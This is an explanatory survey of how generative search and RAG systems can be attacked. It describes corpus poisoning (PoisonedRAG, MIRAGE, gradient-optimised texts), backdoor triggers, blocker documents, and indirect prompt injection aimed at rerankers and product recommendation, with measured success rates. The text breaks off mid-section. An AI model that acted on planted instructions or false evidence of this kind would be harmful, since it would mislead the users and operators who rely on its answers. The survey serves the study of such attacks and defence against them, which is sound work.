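# Vulnerabilities of generative systems used for information retrieval

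## How generative search works and what counts as a failure

In generative search, a computer system fetches documents and a large language model writes an answer from them. A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text in response to a prompt. ChatGPT with web search, Google's Gemini and Perplexity all work this way, as do many assistants that companies use to search their own files. A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of links for the person to read, whereas a generative one processes the documents itself and returns a finished answer with a handful of links.

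The general name for the design is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A generative search engine is a RAG system that fetches from the open web, where anyone can publish. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses "RAG system" only for systems that search closed, curated collections, but here the term also covers those that search the open web. Generative retrieval is a narrower term for a technique in which a model finds a document by generating its identifier. The search step can be built this way, but the failures described below do not depend on it.

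Security researchers start by asking who supplies the input to each stage of such a system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. In generative search, these are the points where an outsider can put content into the system or get content out of it.

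### One question, stage by stage

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put 651 questions about US home internet to the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, 13 times each, and logged the resulting searches. They used small models (GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) through the companies' programming interfaces, so the consumer apps may behave somewhat differently. The logs still show steps that ordinary users never see.

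A generative search system first rewrites the user's question as search queries. ChatGPT's model turned each question into about four keyword-style searches, which kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of its searches and a brand the user had not named to 28%. Gemini's model wrote about three searches in natural language and stayed closer to the original question. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on traces recorded from ChatGPT's own website. In 1,600 runs, GPT-5.5 Instant never searched for the question exactly as typed. When the question was in Chinese, 69.6% of runs searched only in English.

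The model draws on its training as well as the person's question when it rewrites the question into search queries. ChatGPT's model wrote a brand into its searches in 67% of cases where it would have recommended that brand without searching, against 11% otherwise. Web publishers can't directly control the rewriting and can hardly predict it, since two runs of the same question on the same day shared only 2.7% of their queries. Anyone who wants a page found therefore has to write for a range of likely searches.

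The queries then go to the retriever, the stage that picks a few candidate documents out of the whole collection. One long-established method matches words. Its usual scoring rule, BM25, adds up a contribution from each query word *t* for a document *d*:

IDF(*t*) × *f* × (*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × length of *d* / average length))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, IDF is a weight that grows as fewer documents contain the word, and *k* and *b* are constants. The fraction levels off as *f* rises, so each repetition of "reliable" adds less to a page's score than the one before. Longer documents score lower for the same *f*. Dense retrieval matches by meaning instead. A neural network turns the query and each document into vectors (lists of numbers), and the retriever ranks documents by how closely their vectors align with the query's, usually measured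 by the inner product or the cosine of the angle between them. A page about dropped connections can match a query about reliability even if they share no words.

Systems often combine several rankings. *SAGEO Arena* (2026), a test environment that rebuilds the full pipeline, scores passages by word matching and merges the resulting ranks by reciprocal rank fusion. Each ranking gives a passage 1/(*c* + rank) points, where *c* is a constant, and the passage's final score is the sum. It is harder to establish how commercial engines rank pages. Chen and Koudas found that a page's rank in ChatGPT correlated more with its similarity in meaning to the queries (0.20) than with its BM25 score (0.08). Both correlations are low, and most of the order depends on signals they could not observe. A high Google rank is also a poor predictor of what ChatGPT retrieves, because 97% of the pages it retrieved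 were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries.

On the open web, strangers' text enters the system at retrieval. Anyone with a website or a forum account can write something that the retriever may pick up. A planted document is one that an attacker adds or edits for that purpose. It must be retrieved before it can be cited. In the replay, all 22,315 pages that ChatGPT cited had first come back from its own search.

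The reranker then reorders the candidates and passes on the best. A common type is the cross-encoder, a model that processes the query and one passage together and scores the pair. It can compare them in more detail than a dense retriever, which encodes each separately, but it needs a fresh computation for every pair and so suits only a short list. Some systems use a language model as the reranker. The same publishers control the input as before, but this stage analyzes their wording more closely. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites an evaluation by Medrano and colleagues in which searching with several queries brought in more relevant documents, but reranking and limits on the length of the model's input then erased the gain. Reranking and length limits can also exclude a planted document that was retrieved.

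The generator, the language model that writes the answer, receives the remaining passages in one long input, together with the operator's standing instructions and the user's question. The passages may come from someone unknown to both the operator and the user. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST report on attacks against AI systems, trace many security weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Text in a document that the model treats as an instruction is called prompt injection.

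A source's position can affect whether a model cites it, even when no one is trying to manipulate the answer. Chen and Koudas showed the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated the order. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini's cited it in 57–59% regardless of position. So for at least one of these models, a publisher who gains rank also gains some influence over what the model writes.

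The last step is citation. Mochizuki and colleagues formally describe an answer as a series of sentences, each with its own set of cited sources, which can be empty. In the replay, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages it had ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. Jiang and colleagues report about 23 main candidates and 6.5 cited pages per answer for GPT-5.5 Instant, but the second figure includes supporting pages that are attached to a chosen reference and that a reader may never see listed.

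The links under an answer do not show all of its sources. In 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question had not mentioned, none of the cited pages named that brand. Some of these names presumably come from the model's training and others from pages it consulted but did not cite.

### Company files, the open web and search agents

The stages are much the same when a company uses a RAG system on its own documents, but different people can write to the collection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts its account of the pipeline before retrieval, with the step that cuts raw files into chunks and turns them into vectors. An attacker needs a way into that step, such as an account on a shared drive or a support ticket that the system will index. The collection may also hold content worth stealing, which Xu and colleagues call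 protected knowledge. The system may use this content to support an answer but must not reveal more of it than a policy allows. Three of the survey's four attack surfaces involve getting material in or steering its use (poisoning the collection, manipulating retrieval and exploiting the retrieved text). The fourth is extracting private content through questions.

A generative search engine draws on a collection with less confidential material and far more authors. Mochizuki and colleagues assume that the web always contains some malicious content and examine how easily it could reach an answer. They collected 3,861 answers about the policies of US and Japanese political parties and sorted the cited sites by how hard it is to publish there. Sites where users or owners can publish without an editor supplied at most 0.1% of GPT-5's citations. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was 12.9% in the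 United States and 17.2% in Japan. The researchers did not plant any content, so these figures measure exposure, and an attack through those sites might still fail.

A search agent is a language model that searches repeatedly, reads pages and may use other tools to finish a task. Traces collected by Jiang and colleagues show how this differs from producing a single answer. GPT-5.5 Instant averaged 1.45 queries per run and almost always searched in one round, while GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged 11.8 queries over 3.2 rounds. GPT-5.4 Thinking's queries also became narrower in later rounds. The share restricted to a particular website rose from 25.1% to 54.7%, and the share with a quoted phrase rose from 1.0% to 22.7%. Simple factual questions seldom led to a second round, but questions that required the model to combine information usually did. The comparison is rough because the two settings answered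 different sets of questions (80 and 30), but the gap is large.

Repeated searching matters for security because text found in one search can affect the next. Even the small ChatGPT model often searched again for vendors it had found in its first results. An outsider whose page appears in an early search may therefore influence which pages the agent looks for next. If the agent can also send messages or run code, Vassilev and colleagues warn, hostile text in its input could make it take actions chosen by the attacker.

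### Two meanings of "vulnerability"

Security researchers and search researchers both use the word "vulnerability" for what can go wrong in these systems, but with slightly different meanings. NIST's *vulnerability* entry lists several definitions. The most common describes a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that "could be exploited or triggered by a threat source". This is slightly broader than a weakness that an attacker can use, which is how it is often read. NIST's *threat source* entry also includes situations that trigger a weakness by accident, and one variant names natural disasters and human error. Vassilev and colleagues use a narrower scope in their report on AI. They acknowledge that design flaws can cause failures such as inaccuracy without an adversary, but they exclude those failures.

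Search researchers have lately proposed a much wider meaning. Sun, Allawati and colleagues (2026), in *VulGen*, the proposal for a workshop at the information-retrieval conference SIGIR, associate vulnerability research with the circumstances in which a generative system "could go wrong". They name three directions:

- Attacks through input, with corpus poisoning (putting planted documents into the searched collection), prompt injection and manipulative search engine optimisation as examples.
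- Harm through output, such as misinformation that the model has made up. Their list of representative vulnerabilities extends to effects on people, including "intellectual laziness".
- Bias and unforeseen consequences when models serve as parts of a larger pipeline, for instance when a model that ranks documents favours text written by language models.

Sun and colleagues present this as provisional. They write that "the concept still remains unclear", and they hoped that workshop participants would help to settle its scope by collecting real cases. The proposal describes the attacks as arriving in input from the system's users, but poisoned documents usually come from whoever can write to the collection, who need not be a user. The directions also overlap. If a planted page leads an assistant to give false advice, that is both an attack through input and a harm through output. A ranking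 bias towards machine-written text can arise without an attacker, but an attacker who learns of it can exploit it by having a language model write the planted page.

That last case is a good reason to keep two terms. A *failure mode* is any way in which the system produces a wrong or harmful result, with or without an attacker. An *exploitable flaw* is a weakness that an attacker can trigger on purpose. This definition is narrower than NIST's because it excludes accidents. The ranking bias is a failure mode, but only a test can show whether someone can use it reliably enough to make it an exploitable flaw too.

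### What a test of an attack measures

Such a test needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker might want the system to give a false answer, stop answering or leak private data. The attacker's knowledge ranges from all of the model's weights (a white-box attack) to almost nothing (a black-box attack). Of the abilities that Vassilev and colleagues list, the two that matter most for search are sending queries to the system and controlling a resource, such as a web page, that the model will read.

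In the internet provider example, a dishonest competitor wants assistants to tell people that a certain provider has weekly outages. The competitor can question the assistant like any customer and publish pages on its own website, but it knows nothing about the retriever and cannot alter the model. This is a complete threat model, and the attacker is weak by the standards of the research literature. It also helps to specify in advance whether the attacker knows which questions people will ask. Xu and colleagues separate attacks on questions known beforehand from attacks on whatever people may later ask about a topic. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 31 fall into the second, harder category, which also includes open-ended extraction of unknown records.

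The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Say the competitor publishes its page, and researchers ask 100 questions about the provider. The page reaches the generator for 40 of them, and 30 of those 40 answers repeat the false claim. The success rate is 30%, the product of two rates:

40/100 (the model reads the page) × 30/40 (the answer repeats the claim) = 30/100

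Mochizuki and colleagues call the two hurdles the retrieval condition and the generation condition. An end-to-end test measures both together, since the planted page must be retrieved and ranked highly enough to be read before the model can repeat its claim. A frozen-context test skips retrieval and gives the page directly to the generator. If the model repeated the claim at the same rate, the result of that test would be 75% for the same page and the same model. Frozen-context results can be useful for studying the generator, but they give little indication of how often the competitor would succeed in practice.

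The measured success rate can also change a good deal with the baseline and the number of runs. If five of the 100 answers mentioned weekly outages before the planted page existed, at most the increase over those five can be attributed to the attack. One run per question is too few because the searches vary so much. When Jiang and colleagues ran each of 80 questions 20 times on GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the candidate pages for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs. A planted page could easily appear in one run and be absent from the next.

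## Planted documents that the retriever selects

Corpus poisoning requires no access to the language model. The attacker adds a document to the collection, and the retriever selects it when someone asks a question that it matches. Researchers have studied this attack on RAG systems more than any other. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 are mainly about planting content before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers are mainly about protecting that stage.

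In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) formally derive two conditions for a planted document to succeed. The retrieval condition is that it ranks among the top *k* passages for the target question, which the system passes to the generator. The generation condition is that it leads the generator to give the attacker's answer. They check the second condition by giving the generator only the planted text, because they expect text that works alone to also work alongside other passages. The two conditions can conflict, since a bare copy of the question would rank very high but give the generator no information, while a persuasive false article may not rank high enough to be retrieved.

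### Why one text can be close to many questions

A dense retriever gives a document *T* this score for a question *Q*:

S(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(*f*(*Q*), *g*(*T*))

Here *f* and *g* are the networks that produce the two vectors (some retrievers use a single network for both), and Sim is the inner product or the cosine. The formula has no term for whether the document is true or who wrote it. An attacker who knows the question can therefore write a document to maximise S. The easiest way is to copy the question into the text, because few texts are more similar to a question than the question itself.

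The same arithmetic extends to several questions. Suppose the retriever uses the cosine, so that we can scale every vector to length 1. A text with vector **t** then has this average score over *m* questions with vectors **q**₁ to **q**ₘ:

(**t** · **q**₁ + … + **t** · **q**ₘ) / *m* = **t** · **c**, where **c** = (**q**₁ + … + **q**ₘ) / *m*

The best possible text has a vector pointing in the same direction as **c**, the average of the question vectors, and its average score equals the length of **c**. For two questions whose vectors are 60 degrees apart, a text midway between them scores cos 30°, or 0.87, with each. For 100 questions whose vectors are all at right angles to one another, the best average is only 0.1. One text can therefore score well with many questions only if they are about roughly the same thing. Even a text that scores 0.87 is retrieved only if fewer than *k* genuine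 documents score higher.

*Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), describes an attack by Zhuang and colleagues that averages the vectors of the target questions and works backwards from the average to a text. Another attack, UniC-RAG, groups similar questions and optimises a small set of texts to cover them all. Its success depends on how well the attacker's sample of questions represents what people really ask.

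An attacker who wants a text with a particular vector has to search for it, because words come in discrete units. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues used gradients to do this search, assuming the attacker has the retriever's weights. The gradient estimates how much the score would rise if one token (a word or part of a word) replaced another. The program makes a promising swap, recalculates and repeats. According to *RevPRAG* (2024), a paper on detecting poisoned answers, the swaps raise the text's similarity to a whole set of training questions. Su and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual search examines too few candidate swaps, and they developed a more systematic version called Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent. Tran and colleagues say this method makes poisoning more effective, and Xu and colleagues say it produces a single passage that the retriever selects even for unseen questions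 and in new subject areas.

These searches tend to produce gibberish that the retriever ranks highly but that has little effect on the generator's answer. When Zou and colleagues planted texts made with Zhong's method in a collection of Wikipedia passages, the texts made up 99% of the retrieved passages but produced the attacker's answer for only 1% of the questions.

### PoisonedRAG

The attacker in PoisonedRAG chooses a question and a false answer to it, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. The attacker can add a few texts to the collection but cannot read the rest of it, and cannot inspect or query the generator. In the black-box version the attacker cannot inspect or query the retriever either, while in the white-box version the attacker has the retriever's weights. Both versions assume that the attacker knows the exact wording of the question.

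Each planted text has two parts. One is a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer. A language model writes it, and the attacker keeps it if a model given only that passage produces the false answer. This took fewer than three attempts on average. The other part is meant to make the retriever select the text. In the black-box version, it is the question itself, placed before the passage. In the white-box version, a gradient search alters the question's wording to raise the retrieval score further, which makes the wording odd.

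Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three public sets of factual questions, with 100 target questions from each. They planted five texts per question, and the retriever passed five passages to the generator. The black-box attack on Google's PaLM 2 succeeded for 97% of questions on Natural Questions (2.7 million genuine passages), 99% on HotpotQA (5.2 million) and 91% on MS MARCO (8.8 million). Across eight generators, the rate ranged from 88% to 99%. The white-box attack, which uses the retriever's weights, had similar success rates with PaLM 2 (97%, 94% and 90%), so an attacker who knows the question does not need gradients.

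The size of the collection hardly mattered. On 21 million passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the black-box attack still succeeded for 94–100% of questions. Under the scoring formula, a planted text competes only with the few documents that score near the top for the same question, so millions of passages on other subjects add no competition.

Both parts of the text were usually necessary. On Natural Questions, the question alone filled all five places and succeeded 3% of the time. The false passage alone filled 48% of the places and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the false passage alone succeeded every time. Its questions are about twice as long as those in Natural Questions, so a passage that answers one probably repeats much of its wording.

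The number of planted texts matters much more than the size of the collection, because the generator receives only a few passages. In the internet provider example, suppose the retriever passes on five passages, and the best genuine ones score 0.82, 0.79, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.71. The competitor plants two texts, which score 0.85 and 0.80. These replace the genuine passages at 0.74 and 0.71, so the generator receives three genuine passages and two false ones.

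Zou and colleagues measured how often the generator gives in to such a mixture. They fixed the number of planted texts among the five passages, which makes this a frozen-context test, and recorded how often PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer:

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
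| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted text against four genuine passages won about half the time, so the attacker doesn't need a majority. To turn these figures into an end-to-end estimate, suppose that each of the competitor's two texts has a 90% chance of reaching the generator, independently of the other. Both arrive in 81% of cases and exactly one in 18%. With the Natural Questions figures, the expected success rate is

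0.81 × 0.76 + 0.18 × 0.48 = 0.70

Planting a third text would give the attacker another chance at retrieval and, if retrieved, would push out another legitimate passage. In practice the chances are not independent, since texts built around the same question tend to be retrieved or missed together.

Some of the reported success rates are too high because the main measure counted any response that contained the attacker's answer. When Zou and colleagues read the Natural Questions responses themselves, the success rate of the black-box attack on GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%. In one response that the automatic measure had counted as a success, GPT-4 attributed the false claim to "an alternate universe" and then gave the correct answer.

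The attack also has little effect on other questions. The retriever returned the black-box texts for 0.3% of 1,000 untargeted questions, and the texts changed none of the answers. An operator who checks accuracy on a general sample of questions would see nothing wrong.

More elaborate systems resisted the attack somewhat better. The success rate fell to 73–87% on Self-RAG, whose model is trained to judge when retrieved passages are useful, and to 74–78% on CRAG, which first grades the passages for relevance. A simple search agent gave the false answer for 72%, 58% and 52% of questions on the three sets. The agent writes its own searches, so a text built around the user's original question probably matches those searches less well.

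### One document and an unknown question

Planting five texts for every question requires many texts, which someone may notice. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question. Its two attack variants, together called CorruptRAG, outperformed existing attacks on several datasets in the paper's own tests. The attacker must still know each question in advance and prepare a text for it.

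In *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker plants a single document and knows nothing about the collection, the retriever, the generator or the questions. Ten earlier attacks in the paper's comparison, including PoisonedRAG, each need at least one kind of inside knowledge or access.

MIRAGE starts from a genuine public document, such as a medical abstract, and replaces one or more of its facts. A language model then writes questions people might ask about those facts, in the voices of six kinds of searcher, from novice to expert. The attacker works some of these questions into the false document, which moves its vector towards the centre of the cluster, much as the averaging argument suggests. A language model then revises the document for up to 20 rounds. After each round, the attacker uses their own substitute models to score the drafts on similarity to the invented questions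 and on how often they mislead a generator that also sees the genuine document.

Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections of long documents: biomedical abstracts (BioASQ), financial reports (FinQA) and news events (TiEBe). The attack had not used the test questions, which were real questions from the datasets. The retriever was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the generator was GPT-4o mini, and a separate language model judged whether each answer made the false claim.

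The headline success rates describe only the generation condition, which is how often an attack succeeds once the retriever has selected the planted document. The BioASQ rate of 78.34% cannot be a share of 1,000 trials, because that would mean 783.4 successes, but it fits 593 successes in the 757 trials where the planted document was retrieved. Multiplying the headline rates by the retrieval rates gives the end-to-end results below, for attacks on a single fact.

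| Collection | Documents | MIRAGE retrieved | MIRAGE end to end | PoisonedRAG retrieved | PoisonedRAG end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 40,100 | 75.7% | 59.3% | 69.6% | 39.2% |
| FinQA | 2,110 | 99.7% | 95.5% | 93.1% | 83.3% |
| TiEBe | 3,110 | 100% | 74.8% | 99.9% | 54.3% |

These rates are high for an attacker who has never seen the system. The end-to-end rates fall sharply, to 18.8%, 17.3% and 15.7%, when one document has to corrupt answers about all the facts in its source. Part of this drop follows from the averaging argument, because questions about different facts point in different directions. On TiEBe, the retriever still selected the document in 89.7% of trials, so most of the loss there came from the generator.

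Passing more documents to the generator did not help in the single-fact BioASQ test. With 20 documents rather than 5, the planted one misled the generator less often when it was present (62.8% against 78.3%), but the retriever included it more often (95.1% against 75.7%), so the attack's end-to-end success rate stayed at about 59–60%.

The design of the attack also involves a trade-off between the two conditions. When Chen and colleagues revised the document only for similarity, retrieval on BioASQ rose to 80.3%, but the end-to-end rate was about 49%. When they also scored the drafts for persuasion, retrieval fell by almost five points and the end-to-end rate rose by ten.

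MIRAGE's measured success rate depends heavily on how the answers are judged. On TiEBe, it was 74.8% with a language model as the judge, but 23.2% with an older automatic method that tests whether one text logically implies another. Chen and colleagues compared both with human labels and found that the language model's judgments matched them far more closely, so the higher figure is the better one to use.

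The PoisonedRAG columns are the closest thing here to an independent reproduction. They come from researchers promoting a rival attack, who changed the method to fit their own rules by planting one document instead of five and using invented questions in place of the real one. When its document was retrieved, this weaker version succeeded in 56% of cases on BioASQ, 89% on FinQA and 54% on TiEBe. In the original tests, one planted text among five succeeded in 44–54% of cases. The re-test therefore supports the finding that a single planted text can often outweigh several genuine ones, but the rates above 90% depend on planting five texts and knowing the question.

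Other methods performed poorly after the same change. Chen and colleagues also adapted DIGA, a black-box attack that uses a genetic algorithm to search for influential words, and the retriever selected its documents in only 0.8% of BioASQ trials. An attack may fail almost entirely when conditions differ slightly from those it was designed for.

### Trigger words and refusals

The retriever selects a backdoor document only when a question contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. The attacker tunes the document's text to score highly for questions with the trigger and poorly for other questions, so the operator is unlikely to find it through ordinary checks.

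Backdoor attacks differ in how much access the attacker needs. According to Tran and colleagues, the attacker in Phantom and AgentPoison only plants text, but needs the weights of both the retriever and the generator to tune it. TrojanRAG requires even more access, because the attacker trains a corrupted retriever that the victim must use. AIP requires no model weights. The attacker puts a trigger, a rare but natural phrase, into an instruction prompt and tunes the prompt together with the planted documents, so anyone who uses the prompt also includes the trigger.

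Chen and colleagues consider backdoors impractical because the attacker must get the trigger into another person's question. This objection is strong when the trigger is a meaningless string, but weaker for attacks such as BadRAG, which according to Xu and colleagues uses natural triggers. If the trigger is the name of an internet provider, customers will type it themselves, and the backdoor becomes an attack on every question about that company.

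Blocker documents are meant to stop the system from answering. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov developed the idea in 2025 with documents written for specific questions. Once the retriever selects one, the generator outputs a refusal. MutedRAG is designed for the same purpose. Security researchers classify blocking answers as an attack on availability and causing false answers as an attack on integrity.

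The generation condition is probably easier to meet when the attacker wants a refusal, because any refusal will do. Many operators tell the model to admit when the passages don't contain the answer, and Zou and colleagues did the same with their test system. In their experiment with copies of the question, none of the five retrieved passages contained any information. The model rarely gave the attacker's answer, but it had no passage to draw the right answer from either. The researchers counted only false answers, so the number of refusals is unknown.

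### How realistic the tests are

PoisonedRAG assumes that the attacker knows the question word for word. This fits commercial search poorly, because systems such as ChatGPT rewrite the question before searching. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase each target question five ways, the black-box success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. The rate could fall further in ChatGPT, because its keyword searches change a question more than these paraphrases, which keep its whole meaning.

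Neither paper's collections are realistic. Those in PoisonedRAG are large, but their passages average fewer than 500 characters, so a planted text competes with little genuine detail. MIRAGE's documents average between about 1,500 and 8,300 characters, but its collections are tiny compared with the web. The PoisonedRAG result on 21 million passages is a poor guide to how MIRAGE would perform on a larger collection, because a text that contains the exact question can outrank almost anything, while one that only resembles likely questions may be outranked as more documents on the subject are added. MIRAGE's retrieval rate was lowest on its largest collection, although the change of subject could also explain that.

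Both studies also rely on questions with one short, checkable answer, which Zou and colleagues chose because they make success easy to count. A dishonest competitor has more to gain from a question that calls for judgement, such as which provider to choose, than from a trivia question. Chen and colleagues paired each question with one correct document, so the planted version competed with fewer genuine sources than it would on a popular topic.

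In the main tests of both PoisonedRAG and MIRAGE, the retriever's top results went straight to the generator. A commercial system may rerank them first, combine several retrievers or filter out untrusted sources. The generators are also no longer the latest models. PoisonedRAG's include GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, and MIRAGE's are GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b. Newer models might compare conflicting passages more carefully, but these experiments don't show whether they do.

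An attacker needs write access to plant a document, and systems differ most in how easy that access is to get. For Wikipedia, Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. The estimate comes from a study of poisoned training data, so it suits a collection built from a saved copy of Wikipedia better than one that follows the live site, where editors can undo the change. A company's own files are harder to add to than the open web, but a document planted there has few competitors because the collection is small.

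## Instructions hidden in retrieved text

A planted document can also contain an instruction. In the internet provider example, the dishonest competitor could add a line to its page telling any AI assistant to recommend the competitor and leave out the other provider. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker writes text that the system later processes instead of typing into the system directly. Unlike the planted texts in PoisonedRAG and MIRAGE, which act as false evidence about the question, an injected instruction can change the answer without providing any evidence if the model acts on it.

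### One stream of text

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as a single sequence of tokens. An operator can label where each passage begins and ends, but the labels are also tokens, and they do not force the model to treat the text between them differently from the rest.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which separate commands from user data so that the database can't interpret the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model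 to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model may act on that line even though the system supplied the CV only as data.

Developers can train a model to prioritize the operator's instructions, or mark retrieved text as data. David C regards both as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't separate them. These methods make the model less likely to follow an injected instruction, but they don't prevent it entirely.

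Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, traced what changes inside a model when such an instruction works. They gave four open models a query and four web documents and asked for the letter of the best source. They then appended to one document an instruction to choose it, and kept the cases where the model's choice changed. They reran these cases with the instruction present, each time replacing one component's output with its output from the run without the instruction. Most replacements had almost no effect, but replacing the output of one or a few attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens to draw information from, restored much of the original choice's probability.

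The researchers examined one of these heads in Llama 3 more closely, using factual questions with a misleading passage. The head copied whichever answer option it attended to rather than weighing evidence, and the misleading text changed which option that was. The model's choice therefore jumped from one option to another instead of weakening gradually. The experiment covers only choices among four letters in cases where the manipulation had succeeded, so it helps explain how a short instruction can overturn a choice but not how often this happens.

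### Whether a complete fix is possible

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues drew attention to the indirect form, which affects applications that take in text from untrusted sources, including every generative search engine. Official statements have since become fairly pessimistic about a complete fix. David C writes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and he advises operators to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

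Companies that sell these systems also expect the problem to persist. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares it to scams aimed at people and calls it unlikely ever to be fully "solved". OpenAI trained a language model to find new attacks on its browser agent, then trained the agent to resist them. It expects this cycle to keep lowering the risk, but says the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. Google, writing about its Workspace office software, also says the problem is not one that can be solved once and then set aside.

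In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Two months later, OWASP's latest list still ranked it first among large language model risks (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

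None of these statements proves impossibility. David C's argument concerns current language models, and a different architecture might keep instructions and data apart. Operators can also limit what the system can do after reading hostile text. Such limits help less when a search engine's only output is an answer, because the attacker may only want to change its recommendation.

### Hijacking the reranker

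An injected instruction can take effect before the generator receives anything. In listwise reranking, the operator gives a language model the query and a numbered list of passages and asks for the numbers in order of relevance. An attacker can add an instruction to a passage telling the model to rank that passage first, and if the model follows it, the ranking changes even though the passage is no more relevant. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Qian and colleagues in which the same kind of attack also worked on rerankers that compare two passages at a time or choose the best from a small set.

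Yin and colleagues appended a fixed instruction to a product listing and placed the listing last among ten candidates. The reranker moved it up to an average rank of 3.8. The top five candidates go on to the generator, and the listing was among them in 65% of cases when one retriever supplied the candidates and 73.5% when the other did.

When Yin and colleagues moved the same attacked listings from sixth to tenth place in the reranker's input, the share it ranked in its top three rose from 31% to 66%. Position had a weaker, opposite effect on the generator. Given the ten products directly, it recommended the attacked one in 13% of cases from sixth place and 11% from tenth. A retriever puts its weakest candidates last, so this reranker was easiest to hijack from the place where a barely relevant page would normally appear.

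Adding a reranker can help the attacker. Across seven attacks, reranking ten products before feeding them to the generator raised the success rate by an average of 16.5 percentage points. Cutting the reranked list to five products lowered the rate by only 4.6 points.

### Seven attacks on product search

Earlier studies of injected text in product recommendation mostly used frozen-context tests, in which the strongest attacks succeeded around 80% of the time. Yin and colleagues tested how many attacks would still work in a full pipeline. They used Amazon's ESCI collection, in which human raters labelled products as exact matches, substitutes, complements or irrelevant to a search. A retriever supplied ten products, a reranker passed on the best five, and a generator recommended three. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, served as both reranker and generator.

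The researchers ran the pipeline once with BM25 and once with a dense retriever, choosing 200 queries for each. For every query, they attacked the product that the reranker had originally ranked tenth. An attack succeeded if the product's title appeared among the three recommendations. Without an attack, that product never reaches the generator, so the baseline success rate is zero.

The seven attacks fall into three groups:

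- The instruction-override attack needs no access to any model. The attacker appends the same text to every listing, telling the model to treat that passage as the most relevant.
- CORE-review, CORE-reason and TAP use a language model to rewrite the added text over several rounds, guided by the target system's output. The sample texts for CORE-review resemble an enthusiastic customer review, and those for CORE-reason resemble a buying guide. TAP's samples demand that the model promote the product and disparage its rivals.
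- STS, SRP and RAF use gradients to search for a string of about 30 tokens. They need the model's weights, and Yin and colleagues tuned them against Qwen3-8B itself, which is the best case for the attacker.

Yin and colleagues count all seven as prompt injection, but the term fits the CORE samples only loosely, because they contain arguments for a product and no command to the model.

For the frozen-context results, the researchers kept the original candidate list, put the edited listing in tenth place and ran the reranker and generator. This setup is slightly more realistic than giving the text directly to the generator. For the end-to-end results, they put the edited listing back into the collection and ran the search again. The table gives the share of the 200 attacked products that the generator recommended.

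| Attack | BM25, frozen context | BM25, end to end | Dense, frozen context | Dense, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 41.0% | 12.0% | 46.0% | 17.5% |
| CORE-review | 51.5% | 46.5% | 58.5% | 47.0% |
| CORE-reason | 44.5% | 48.0% | 54.5% | 59.0% |
| TAP | 57.0% | 39.5% | 56.5% | 41.0% |
| SRP | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| RAF | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| STS | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

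### Where the instruction-override attack fails

The instruction-override attack loses the most in the full pipeline. With the dense retriever, 136 of the 200 attacked listings came back from the search, 51 reached the generator and 35 ended up among the recommendations:

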